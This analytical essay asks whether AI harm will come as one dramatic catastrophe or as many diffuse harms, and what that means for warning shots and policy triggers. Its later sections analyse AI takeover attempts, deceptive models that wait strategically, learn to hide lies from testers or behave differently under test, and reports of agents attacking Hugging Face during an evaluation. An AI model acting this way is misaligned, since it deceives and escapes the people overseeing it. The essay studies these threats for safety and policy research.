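# Whether AI catastrophes will come as one dramatic event or as many smaller harms, and what that means for a triggering event

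## What do "warning shot" and "discrete trigger" mean?

Many people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect governments to restrict it only after it has caused a disaster. They usually compare such a disaster to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 or the attacks of September 11, 2001. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* that the head of an AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because governments would then regulate. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, predicted in November 2026 that "we'll see Chernobyl" that year or the next, according to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*, and thought it might make world leaders pay attention. Curi (2026), in *AI companies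 plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately rehearsing for the political backlash to a first catastrophe, which many industry insiders expected within six to twelve months.

There are two reasons to doubt this picture. AI incidents may turn out smaller than people fear, or the total harm may be as large as people fear but spread across thousands of smaller incidents, with no single disaster to react to.

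### Size and concentration

Three invented cases show that these are different claims.

| Case | Total deaths in ten years | Deaths in the worst event | Share of deaths in the worst event |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event kills 10,000 people in a day | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 separate events kill one person each over ten years | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| One event kills 100 people in a day | 100 | 100 | 100% |

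Someone who doubts that incidents will be large expects something like the 100-death case, while someone who doubts that harm will be concentrated expects the ten-year case, in which a hundred times as many people die, at a rate of fewer than three a day.

Severity is the amount of harm one incident causes, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit. The unit matters because the same comparison can stand for very different events. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* explains that Hinton uses "Chernobyl" to mean a cyberattack on power infrastructure or an outage that disrupts the financial system for a week. Such an event could cost billions of dollars and kill few people.

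Concentration is the share of all AI harm in a period that comes from the single worst event. It is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how bad that event is, and a low value doesn't rule out a shock. If AI killed a million people in a decade and the worst event killed 10,000 of them, concentration would be only 1%, but that event would be as large as the disaster in the table's first row.

Two statistical terms help distinguish the questions. An exceedance probability is the chance that at least one event in a given period is larger than a stated size. A distribution of event sizes has a heavy tail when very large events are rare but not negligible, so a few of them can make up much of the total.

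All of this depends on what counts as one event. An AI incident is a real event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses the word more narrowly. In its *Name it to tame it*, an incident involves actual harm, and a potentially harmful event is a "hazard". The same definition covers "an event, circumstance or series of events", so if one faulty medical system caused all the deaths in the ten-year case, an investigator could log a single incident with 10,000 deaths. Concentration would then rise from 0.01% to 100%. For questions about political reaction, it is sensible to count as one event whatever officials and the public could recognise as one event at the time.

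Diffuse harm is spread over many events, victims, places or years, with no single event that represents the whole. In the ten-year case, the harm is spread over time. Harm can also be spread over many places but concentrated in time. If 10,000 people died on one day, with 100 deaths in each of 100 countries, the total would be a great disaster, but each government would be dealing with a death toll the size of a bad accident's.

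The spread of harm over several causes is harder to see. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) raises this problem for Anthropic's safety policy, which looked for catastrophic risk in individual models. Several models that each stay below the danger threshold might exceed it together. Similarly, Chin (2025) writes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that when several AI agents (programs that act on their own) interact, it may be impossible to trace the harm back to any one of them. Finally, harm can spread over victims. A billion-dollar theft may ruin one bank, or it may cost 100 million people ten dollars each, many of whom will never notice.

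### Broad and narrow warning shots

AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term in AI safety writing to "What failure looks like", a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. The page defines a warning shot as an AI-caused event that greatly increases concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. A footnote distinguishes a broad usage, which covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, from a narrow one, which requires disastrous consequences such as mass death.

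The broad sense needs a threshold, since almost any AI mishap worries somebody. One demanding version requires over half of the governments, AI researchers and other relevant people who had been sceptical or dismissive to become much more worried about existential risk. Very few events would meet that threshold. COVID-19 probably didn't meet it for existential risk from pandemics, although AISafety.info offers it as a possible warning shot about biological risk.

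People disagree about whether warning shots will come partly because they disagree about what counts as one. Someone who has in mind an AI system trying and failing to seize a country will expect few, because the system has to be capable enough to try but too weak to succeed. If AI assistants embezzling money or threatening their users also count, there will probably be plenty.

The two senses also differ in whether a warning shot can be ignored. Under the broad definition, a disaster that everybody ignored was not a warning shot. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the race to build human-level AI, uses the narrow definition, a "limited, sub-existential disaster", which leaves open whether anyone reacts. In the model, such a disaster does not remove the pressure to race, because the harm lowers the leader's and the follower's payoffs equally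 and so cancels out when a developer compares the two positions. The exception is a disaster severe enough to make regulators impose liability or otherwise change the payoffs.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses "warning shot" in another way, to mean tangible early evidence of dangerous tendencies in AI agents, which need not involve any deaths. Other things equal, it is better for such evidence to appear while there is still time to act on it, but the attention it attracts may not be enough to solve a difficult technical problem.

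For policy questions, the most useful definition of a "warning shot" is an event, short of the worst outcome, that makes many decision-makers take AI risk much more seriously. This definition doesn't specify how severe the event must be, so we can ask how much harm it takes to produce that reaction.

### Discrete triggers and tipping events

A discrete trigger is one identifiable event that leads governments or companies to take a restrictive step they would not otherwise have taken at that time. A warning shot is an event that changes minds, whether or not institutions act on it. Either can happen without the other. Ministers may be frightened by an event but pass no new rules, and a company may halt a training run after an accident that the public never hears about.

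The last part of the definition, "would not otherwise have taken then", is the hardest to check, because a law that follows an incident may already have been planned. According to Інше ТВ's *Бунт алгоритмів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, China was preparing a comprehensive AI law on its own schedule in the summer of 2026, before the autumn's wave of new laws and lawsuits. If China passes that law on schedule, no incident triggered it, but an incident that leads China to pass it two years early is a trigger, even though the law would have passed eventually.

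A trigger does not have to involve any harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a coordinated halt to dangerous AI development, which might start from evidence that a system poses an acute risk of catastrophe. Similarly, according to Інше ТВ, a bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress would let a court stop a model that threatens more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The 100-death case would meet that threshold while it was still only a threat. The ten-year case, in which people die one at a time, would meet it only if the court added the deaths together.

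A tipping event, unlike a discrete trigger, is the last shock that makes an already weakened society collapse. The idea belongs to accounts of accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms add up and interact until they produce an existential catastrophe. Suppose an AI-assisted attack stops all payments in a country for a week. If parliament responds by restricting AI, the attack was a discrete trigger. If years of fraud, unemployment and distrust have already weakened the country and the attack makes it collapse, the attack was a tipping event, and there may be no functioning parliament left to respond. Інше ТВ calls the agent incidents of 2026 a "last straw" on top of accumulated risks, but in its account legislation followed, so they are candidates for discrete triggers.

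### Hard cases

If an AI agent tries to escape its safeguards and its operators catch it before it does any damage, the event is a near miss. Its severity is zero, so it can be a warning shot in the broad sense but not the narrow one, and AISafety.info uses this example to separate the two. The OECD would call it a hazard, and perhaps a serious hazard. techUK, a British technology trade association, quotes the definition of a serious hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or AI disaster". Restrictions can follow an event that falls short of the feared disaster. AISafety.info describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 as a turning point in American views of nuclear risk. Mediafax's *Un laureat Nobel avertizează* reports that Hinton has compared recent incidents with AI agents to that accident and regards them as warnings of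 something worse.

A laboratory demonstration is harder to classify. If researchers show in a controlled test that a model will deceive its operators, the result hardly counts as an AI incident, because nothing has happened outside the laboratory. It is still the kind of evidence that *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes, and if a government restricts the model because of it, the demonstration is a discrete trigger. A test can also become an incident, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation.

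A year of AI-related job losses could do enormous total harm and create the political will to restrict AI without any accident. But a year of layoffs is not one identifiable event, so if parliament acts because unemployment has risen month after month, it is responding without a discrete trigger. Perhaps more likely, a smaller event will come to represent all the job losses, such as one company's announcement that it is replacing half its staff. That announcement would then be the trigger, although it accounts for a tiny part of the harm. A slow run of layoffs can also make a response less likely, because it gives people time to get used to the harm. This is called habituation, and it means that it takes a larger event to provoke the same response.

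The last case depends on attribution, the public or official judgement that AI caused an event, whether or not that judgement is right. If an AI-assisted attack shuts down a power grid and officials blame a foreign state, they may respond with sanctions or retaliation and leave AI alone. A very severe AI incident would then have produced neither a warning shot nor a trigger for restricting AI. Curi describes a real case from 2026 with many possible culprits, a campaign against South Korean financial organisations. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, a hacker from China allegedly used tools built on Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. One could blame the hacker, China, the banks, the developers of either set of models, or AI in general. Conversely, a blackout that people wrongly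 blame on AI can still trigger a law.

### Published scales of catastrophe

Existing taxonomies grade AI catastrophes mainly by how bad they are, how fast they come and how hard they are to stop. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) grades actual harm as an incident, a serious incident or a disaster, and has fewer grades for potential harm.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, add persistence. They searched 130 works for scenarios in which people lose control of AI, found 40, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. Severity in their scheme is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to stop the system from doing further damage and to interrupt the damage already under way. This gives three grades:

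- "Deviation", which causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain.
- "Bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.
- "Strict" loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the line between the first two grades at $1.4 billion, which they derive from a threshold for national-level events in a 2011 US government risk assessment.

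Stix and colleagues use the same estimate of economic damage for both axes of the scheme, so a brief disaster and a persistent one that cost the same land on the same spot. All 12 scenarios cost between $30 billion and $550 trillion, so even the least costly is at about twenty times the threshold. This range reflects which scenarios writers describe in detail, and Stix and colleagues make no claim about how likely any of them is. The threshold also applies to each event separately, so 1,400 attacks that cost $1 million each count as 1,400 Deviations, even though a single attack that costs $1.4 billion reaches the threshold.

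Speed matters more in Chin's work, which treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate catastrophic risks. Chin also lists the traits that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses to select systemic risks, including high velocity, cascading effects and difficulty of reversal. Slow harm has less velocity, but it may cascade just as much and be just as hard to reverse. Chin sets a high bar for "catastrophic", giving the example of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, so none of the three cases in the table would qualify on deaths alone.

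None of these scales measures how concentrated a harm is, and they are a poor fit for the most diffuse of the feared outcomes, gradual human disempowerment. In this outcome, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, and there may be no event to place on the scales. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their taxonomy because of its uncertain nature.

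## How could AI do catastrophic harm without a single catastrophic event?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that humanity could lose its future through a long series of smaller disruptions, none of which would look decisive at the time. In Kasirzadeh's view, the philosopher Toby Ord leaves out this possibility when he defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Under that definition, smaller harms can never amount to an existential catastrophe, however many there are and however bad the total.

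Other writers reach similar conclusions from different arguments, but they disagree about whether the process ends in a disaster that everyone can see. This disagreement matters to anyone who expects a disaster to prompt action.

### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. In the decisive hypothesis, a single extremely capable AI system causes the catastrophe. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills everyone because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. In the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until one more shock causes permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this shock a "triggering event", but it causes collapse only because the earlier disruptions have already weakened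 society.

Kasirzadeh's argument relies on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A collapse begins with a small failure, such as a bug in one AI model, that spreads to whatever depends on that model. The effect then grows, either because other systems build on the faulty output or because a feedback loop amplifies it. Finally, the whole system passes a critical point and changes abruptly. In one of her loops, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance, which further weakens democratic institutions.

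Banking provides a real example. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that banks spent decades reducing the cash they held in reserve, and for a long time they could still withstand shocks. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its troubles didn't lead to stricter rules. Once reserves had fallen far enough, a shock could start a crisis. The quiet years before such a crisis are therefore poor evidence that the system is safe.

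Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a "perfect storm" set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are everywhere. Five kinds of harm have built up by then:

- Manipulation: personalised propaganda and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and each successful manipulation leaves people more open to the next.
- Insecurity: criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids, while laboratories with little expertise use AI to design deadlier pathogens. People can no longer tell whether a document, or a message from a friend, is genuine.
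- Surveillance and lost trust: democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens, who change their behaviour because somebody might be watching.
- Economic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the global economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
- Rights infringement: constant data collection destroys privacy, and AI systems single people out for discriminatory scrutiny.

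Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI has already made unstable, and riots follow. Efforts to restore order fail because people have learned to distrust one another and whatever they read. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to malfunction under the strain. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

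This story doesn't fit the theory very well. In theory, a modest shock should be enough to destroy a sufficiently fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a historic disaster even for a healthy one, so it is hard to know how much of the collapse to blame on the years of accumulated damage. It is also mainly the causes that are spread out, not the harm, since most of the deaths presumably occur in the blackouts, riots and wars at the end. The story also includes earlier attacks on national power grids, any of which might have provoked governments to act.

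The hypothesis assumes that the world is so tightly connected that local failures spread, and that society becomes less able to correct itself as disruptions mount. Past civilisations have collapsed without permanently ruining humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more integrated than any of them, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but the world economy recovered, so it is only weak evidence that the damage would be permanent. The second assumption remains untested, and Kasirzadeh leaves computer simulations to future work. She gives no probability for this kind of catastrophe, claiming only that there is no inherent reason to think it less plausible than a decisive one.

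### Interacting harms

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) gives a closely related account that explains more fully why harms would make each other worse. A polycrisis is a set of interacting crises. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, breaks his model into three claims: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, together these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and the combined damage will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

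The argument depends mainly on the claim that harms can interact and make each other worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 100 people and an engineered disease would kill 1,000. If they struck in different decades, 1,100 people would die in total. If the disease arrived while the hospitals were down, it might kill 5,000, even if neither the hackers nor the makers of the disease were any more capable.

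Bales proposes a general mechanism by which harms could interact, rather than arguing for each pair of harms separately. Some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to problems of any kind, which makes all the other harms worse. He describes four ways this could happen.

Inequality and unemployment can undermine the social contract. Bales draws on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that rising inequality pushes more people to seek a place in the elite, and that those who fail may try to overthrow it with the support of a resentful public. Repeated emergencies can also exhaust institutions. In the United Kingdom, the peaks of COVID-19 left the health service with little spare capacity. The rich can pay to avoid many harms, for example by using private hospitals and living in gated communities, so the most powerful people may have less reason than others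 to act. Disinformation also makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

The harms can also reinforce each other in a loop. In one of Bales's examples, disinformation damages the economy, unemployment leaves people alienated, and alienated people are more susceptible to disinformation. If each trip round the loop adds r times the harm that the previous trip added, an initial harm of 1 grows to 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. The total is twice the initial harm when r is 0.5 and ten times when r is 0.9, and it grows without limit when r is 1 or more. Bales worries most about loops that fade slowly or not at all. Nobody has measured r for any of these loops, and a modest error in estimating it could lead us to predict a bad decade when the result would be a catastrophe, or the reverse.

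Bales sees three main paths from a weakened society to existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states might use surveillance and autonomous weapons to help them gain extreme power and keep it for a very long time. People might hand control of most important decisions to AI systems. Or AI systems might seize power, which would take less capability if society were divided and exhausted, especially if people had already given them much of the power. Unlike a takeover, a slow transfer of decisions might happen without an obvious event.

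Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that there are no AI agents with limitless ambitions, like the paperclip maximiser. These assumptions are less exotic than those behind many takeover stories, which is a strength of the model. But he chooses to consider only how things could go wrong. For example, he sets aside the possibility that AI helps defenders more than hackers, and he assumes that harmful interactions will outweigh helpful ones. His argument therefore shows that a polycrisis is worth investigating, which is all he claims, but gives little idea of how likely one is. Some of his evidence is also out of date. When he finished the paper in February 2025, he could still call the hacking abilities of language models rudimentary. That was well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

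### Gradual disempowerment

The idea that people might slowly hand control to AI is older than either paper and goes back to Christiano's 2019 article "What failure looks like". According to *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano describes how misaligned AI, which pursues something other than what people want, could lead to humanity "going out with a whimper".

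Bales, citing Christiano, describes a scenario in which the most powerful groups delegate most of their decisions to AI. As AI does more tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, groups that refuse to delegate lose to those that do. Bales thinks the results could be bad even if the AI systems are very capable, partly because AI may work best when it has an easily measured target. For example, gross domestic product (GDP) is easier to measure than human wellbeing, but an AI told to maximise GDP might choose a highly polluting industrial policy that makes people no better off. By the time anyone wants to reverse this, people may depend on AI too heavily, or understand its decisions too poorly, to do so.

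*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how AI could do catastrophic harm gradually. In this account, humanity as a whole could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions have always needed people to function. We tend to overlook this because no economy or state has ever been able to do without human beings. If AI can replace people, institutions will no longer need them and will be under much less pressure to treat them well.

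Companies produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. In the US, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI does the work, income flows to whoever owns the AI, and companies have less reason to produce what everybody else wants. People might still become richer for a while, through investments or government payments, as their share of economic power shrank. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities would become unaffordable even while the economy boomed.

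Culture also depends on people, because ideas and customs have needed human minds to spread. A belief that destroyed the communities that held it therefore usually died out with them. AI systems can now produce and pass on ideas themselves, which weakens this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. What people posted and wrote about it ended up in later models' training data, and users found that they could get unrelated models to behave like Sydney with a few lines of text. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

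States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gave even dictators a reason to educate their subjects and avoid provoking them too far, because soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can stall. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies and its security from machines has less to fear. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, a country that lives off oil or similar income and so depends less on its citizens. Norway, however, remained a democracy after it discovered oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the need that produced them. But Norway still needs workers and taxpayers, so its example doesn't show what happens when that need is gone.

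None of these changes has to look like a disaster when it happens. A company that replaces its accountants with AI cuts its costs, a government that automates its offices may get less corruption and better services, and a lonely person finds an AI companion endlessly patient. Economic statistics may look excellent throughout. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. If that is right, rising wages would mislead workers when they had the most power to object.

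The obvious remedies can also replace one problem with another by giving the state more power over its citizens. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. This deals with poverty, but the state no longer depends on its citizens for revenue, so their standard of living depends on the government's goodwill. Similarly, a state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more power over what they read and hear.

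The argument assumes that AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost everything, including governing. It also assumes that competition will be strong enough to make companies and countries that hold back lose out, and that people will fail to coordinate while they still have influence. This last assumption seems the most doubtful.

Chin puts gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk in one category, "gradual loss of control", defined as a build-up of disruptions that ends when a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Yet the pathway Chin maps for this category comes from a gradual disempowerment scenario that needs no critical event. In it, AI spreads, displaces human workers and leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. The two ideas are better kept separate because they can end differently. Kasirzadeh expects accumulative risk to end in a collapse that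 nobody could miss, though it may come too late to serve as a warning. Under gradual disempowerment, the economy and the state might keep working smoothly after people had lost control of both.

### Why thresholds miss collective harm

Under many safety rules, a developer tests a model or a regulator assesses an incident, and only a result above a set threshold leads to action. Kasirzadeh's *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* warned that models that each pass their tests may still be dangerous together.

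The simplest way is for small risks to add up across many AI systems. If a rule forbids any system with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, 1,000 systems that each have a 0.1% chance would all be allowed. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if all the systems would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the overall chance would be only 0.1%.

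AI systems can interact in dangerous ways that tests of individual systems can't detect. Suppose a bank's trading program sells shares whenever prices fall quickly, which is a sensible precaution by itself. If hundreds of banks use similar programs, one fall makes them all sell, which pushes prices down further and causes more selling. Because the crash comes from the combination of programs that each work as intended, it would still happen if a regulator made the threshold for individual programs ten times stricter.

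Building on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Vredenburgh finds a related difficulty in the precautionary principle, which roughly forbids policies that carry a sufficient chance of very serious harm. A politician who considers one more AI system will see a real benefit and a negligible increase in risk, and so may conclude that the principle favours going ahead, while one who considers all such systems together may conclude that it favours stopping. Both are applying the principle correctly, because it doesn't specify how many decisions to judge at once. Knowing that the total risk is approaching a dangerous level doesn't help much, because the threshold is vague and no single system seems to push the total past it. Vredenburgh is pessimistic about which view politicians will take, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change.

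Thresholds for harm also fail to catch gradual disempowerment, because replacing a human official with a better machine may do no harm that any existing rule would count, and may do some good. People lose influence, so someone would have to measure influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. For accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. Vredenburgh points to the stress tests that central banks have used since the financial crisis to see how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Central banks know roughly which quantities to test, such as a bank's capital and cash, but nobody has a comparable list for a whole society. Even with such a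 list, someone would have to decide how much AI influence is too much.

### Would people fight back?

All these accounts depend on society failing to correct itself. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that this makes them implausible. He focuses on Kasirzadeh and on Kulveit and colleagues, who he says consider only positive feedback, which reinforces a change, and ignore negative feedback, which opposes it. As a result, he argues, they treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers.

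Jedlička can point to many people who actively resisted new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison training data. Jedlička expects this kind of resistance to grow, partly because AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and profits depend on the technology, and a resistance movement of people who have lost work or autonomy.

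He also argues that people act on what they believe about a situation, whether or not they are right. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Blaming AI for layoffs could have real effects in the same way. Because beliefs can spread much faster than the technology does, a slow change in the economy could produce a sudden change in politics.

Jedlička calls the extreme case a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive and transforms the world. A social singularity is a break in society caused by the expectation that such a point is approaching, and it could happen first. The reaction must be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so a protest or a delayed regulation alone does not qualify. It may or may not stop the technology altogether. Under this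 account, the dramatic event that ends a gradual build-up of harm could be a revolt, without any AI accident.

Jedlička expects the European Union, with its stronger tradition of worker protection, to absorb job losses better than the United States, and China to control both the technology and the public discussion of it more tightly. These institutional differences count against Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". They also mean that some countries might see it happen elsewhere before it reached them.

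Jedlička goes too far when he charges that the gradualists ignore negative feedback altogether. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she says researchers need to find the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Bales, whom Jedlička doesn't discuss, accepts that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation and that a polycrisis might make people warier of AI, but he doubts the extra wariness would make up for the damage to society's ability to act. All of them recognise that people might push back, but none explains in much detail when that would work.

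The best reply to Jedlička comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who had considered more than a year earlier why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. Protest works largely because the powerful need the protesters. A strike hurts an employer who can't replace the strikers, and a government that relies on human police has to worry about whether they will obey. AI weakens both forms of leverage. It may also let a government predict unrest and suppress it early. So although resistance has often worked in the past, that doesn't show it would still work after AI had replaced most of these people.

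Jedlička's own examples fit this reply. The screenwriters could strike effectively because studios still needed them. The Luddites were easier to replace, and he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Conflict can also make the harm worse. In Bales's model, unrest helps make a state too weak to deal with its other problems, and in Kasirzadeh's surveillance loop, resistance leads to more surveillance.

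The disagreement is mostly about timing. If people react while companies and governments still need their work, Jedlička is probably right that the decline will be interrupted. If wages rise at first and the losses become obvious only later, Kulveit and colleagues have the stronger case. Jedlička makes it hard to believe that the decline would be smooth and unopposed, but he doesn't show that opposition would win, and he says that a suppressed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events could follow the gradualists' description for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly without warning. During those years, an observer could infer very little from the absence of serious resistance about which of them was right.

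## Why might any one AI incident do limited damage?

AI could do great damage through harm that builds up slowly, without a single great disaster. Individual incidents may also be smaller than people fear, because AI systems fail early, wait to act or run into practical obstacles, or because somebody stops them. Each of these reasons applies only to some kinds of incident. For instance, an argument about AI systems that conceal their intentions doesn't apply to a faulty software update.

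### The narrow band of capability

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, asked other researchers for believable cases of an AI disaster that frightens people but leaves them able to respond. His own example was an AI system about as clever as a very smart politician, which escapes and tries to take over the world, but people stop it when it has taken over only North Korea. He doubted that anything like this would happen, because he thought only a very narrow range of ability would let a system do frightening damage but not succeed. A system in that range would probably also realise that it was likely to fail, and would wait.

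If this is right, nearly every incident will be either a minor failure of a weak system or a takeover that people cannot undo. The faster AI improves, the less time there will be for anything in between. Suppose the relevant ability doubles every six months. Nobody knows how much more of it a takeover requires than frightening damage does. If it requires eight times as much, the most advanced systems will be able to cause frightening damage for three doublings, or eighteen months, before they can take over. If it requires only twice as much, that period will last six months.

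One answer to Kokotajlo's question accepts the band but describes a possible exception, a system with so little to gain from waiting that it gambles on a 1% chance of success, gets part of the way and fails. The answer puts the probability of something like this at about 5%. Other answers describe systems that could do a lot of damage before defeating themselves. An AI might attack a data centre without realising it was running there, or might care so little about the future that it did something spectacular within the hour and then stopped.

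However, the band is narrow only if "frightening damage" means an attempt to take over the world. Among humans, for example, plenty of people are capable of mass murder or enormous fraud, but none is capable of ruling the world. A participant in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI system that tricks a chief executive into handing over all of a company's money. Another participant objects that the company would try to recover the money and shut the system down, so a clever system wouldn't attempt the fraud. But human fraudsters face the same risk and commit fraud anyway, and an AI with a short-term goal might achieve it before anyone noticed.

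AI ability is also uneven. A system may be excellent at breaking into computers but bad at judging whether it will get away with it. Such a system could spend a long time in the band. Even after the most advanced systems leave the band, people will still be using older and cheaper ones that remain in it. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore a decent reason to expect few failed takeovers, but a poor one to expect few incidents that kill many people.

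### Strategic patience

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* develops the idea that a capable system would wait. Weak systems are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where people will catch them. More capable systems can work out what behaviour people are looking for and predict which attempts to gain power people would detect. Visible failures could therefore become rarer as AI improves, even if developers make no progress in making it safer.

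Training could make this worse. If a developer penalises a model for every lie that testers catch, the model may learn to tell only the lies they miss. The developer would see fewer lies and might conclude that the problem was solved, or that earlier models had lied only because they were less intelligent.

Carlsmith adds that there may never be a period of obvious misbehaviour. Seeing the advantages of money or computing power may take much the same understanding as seeing the disadvantages of getting caught. If so, a system that acquires one will soon acquire the other. It might then behave well long after it was deployed, until something changed the balance of risks. Disorder caused by other AI systems would be one such change, so the slow build-up of smaller harms could make a sudden large event more likely.

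This argument predicts few serious incidents before a large one, so a run of small incidents is ambiguous evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the leading AI systems are dangerous but patient and a 90% chance that they are basically safe. The chance of a year without a serious incident is 90% if the systems are patient and 95% if they are safe. After five such years, the person's estimate of the chance that the systems are dangerous should fall only from 10% to about 8%. Deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour in a contained setting would be more informative than waiting, though a system that can tell a test from real use could behave well in the test.

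Deceptive AI systems have the most reason to wait for the best moment to act if they have similar aims and can count on one another. Participants in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* disagree about whether AI systems will be like this. One side argues that closely related systems could all wait and then act together, and that none would lose much if its developer replaced it with a similar one. The other side sees no reason for AI systems to share the same wrong goals. If they don't, a deceptive system that expected a replacement with different aims would have a reason to act early, while it was still likely to fail. It might also be bad at hiding its deception.

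Developers often replace their models, which favours the second view. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't wait for a moment when nobody could stop them. The argument for waiting also applies only to AI systems with long-term aims of their own. A criminal who uses AI to rob a bank has no reason to wait until AI can take over the world, and a defective medical program doesn't choose when it fails.

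### Physical and organisational bottlenecks

Many of the worst things an AI system, or a person using one, might attempt require more than intelligence. Carlsmith points out that some research needs laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments, and that large facilities are hard to hide. A system that outperforms the best individual specialist may still do worse than an organisation of specialists with good tools. An AI could pay people to help or trick them into it, but any helper might make a mistake or call the police.

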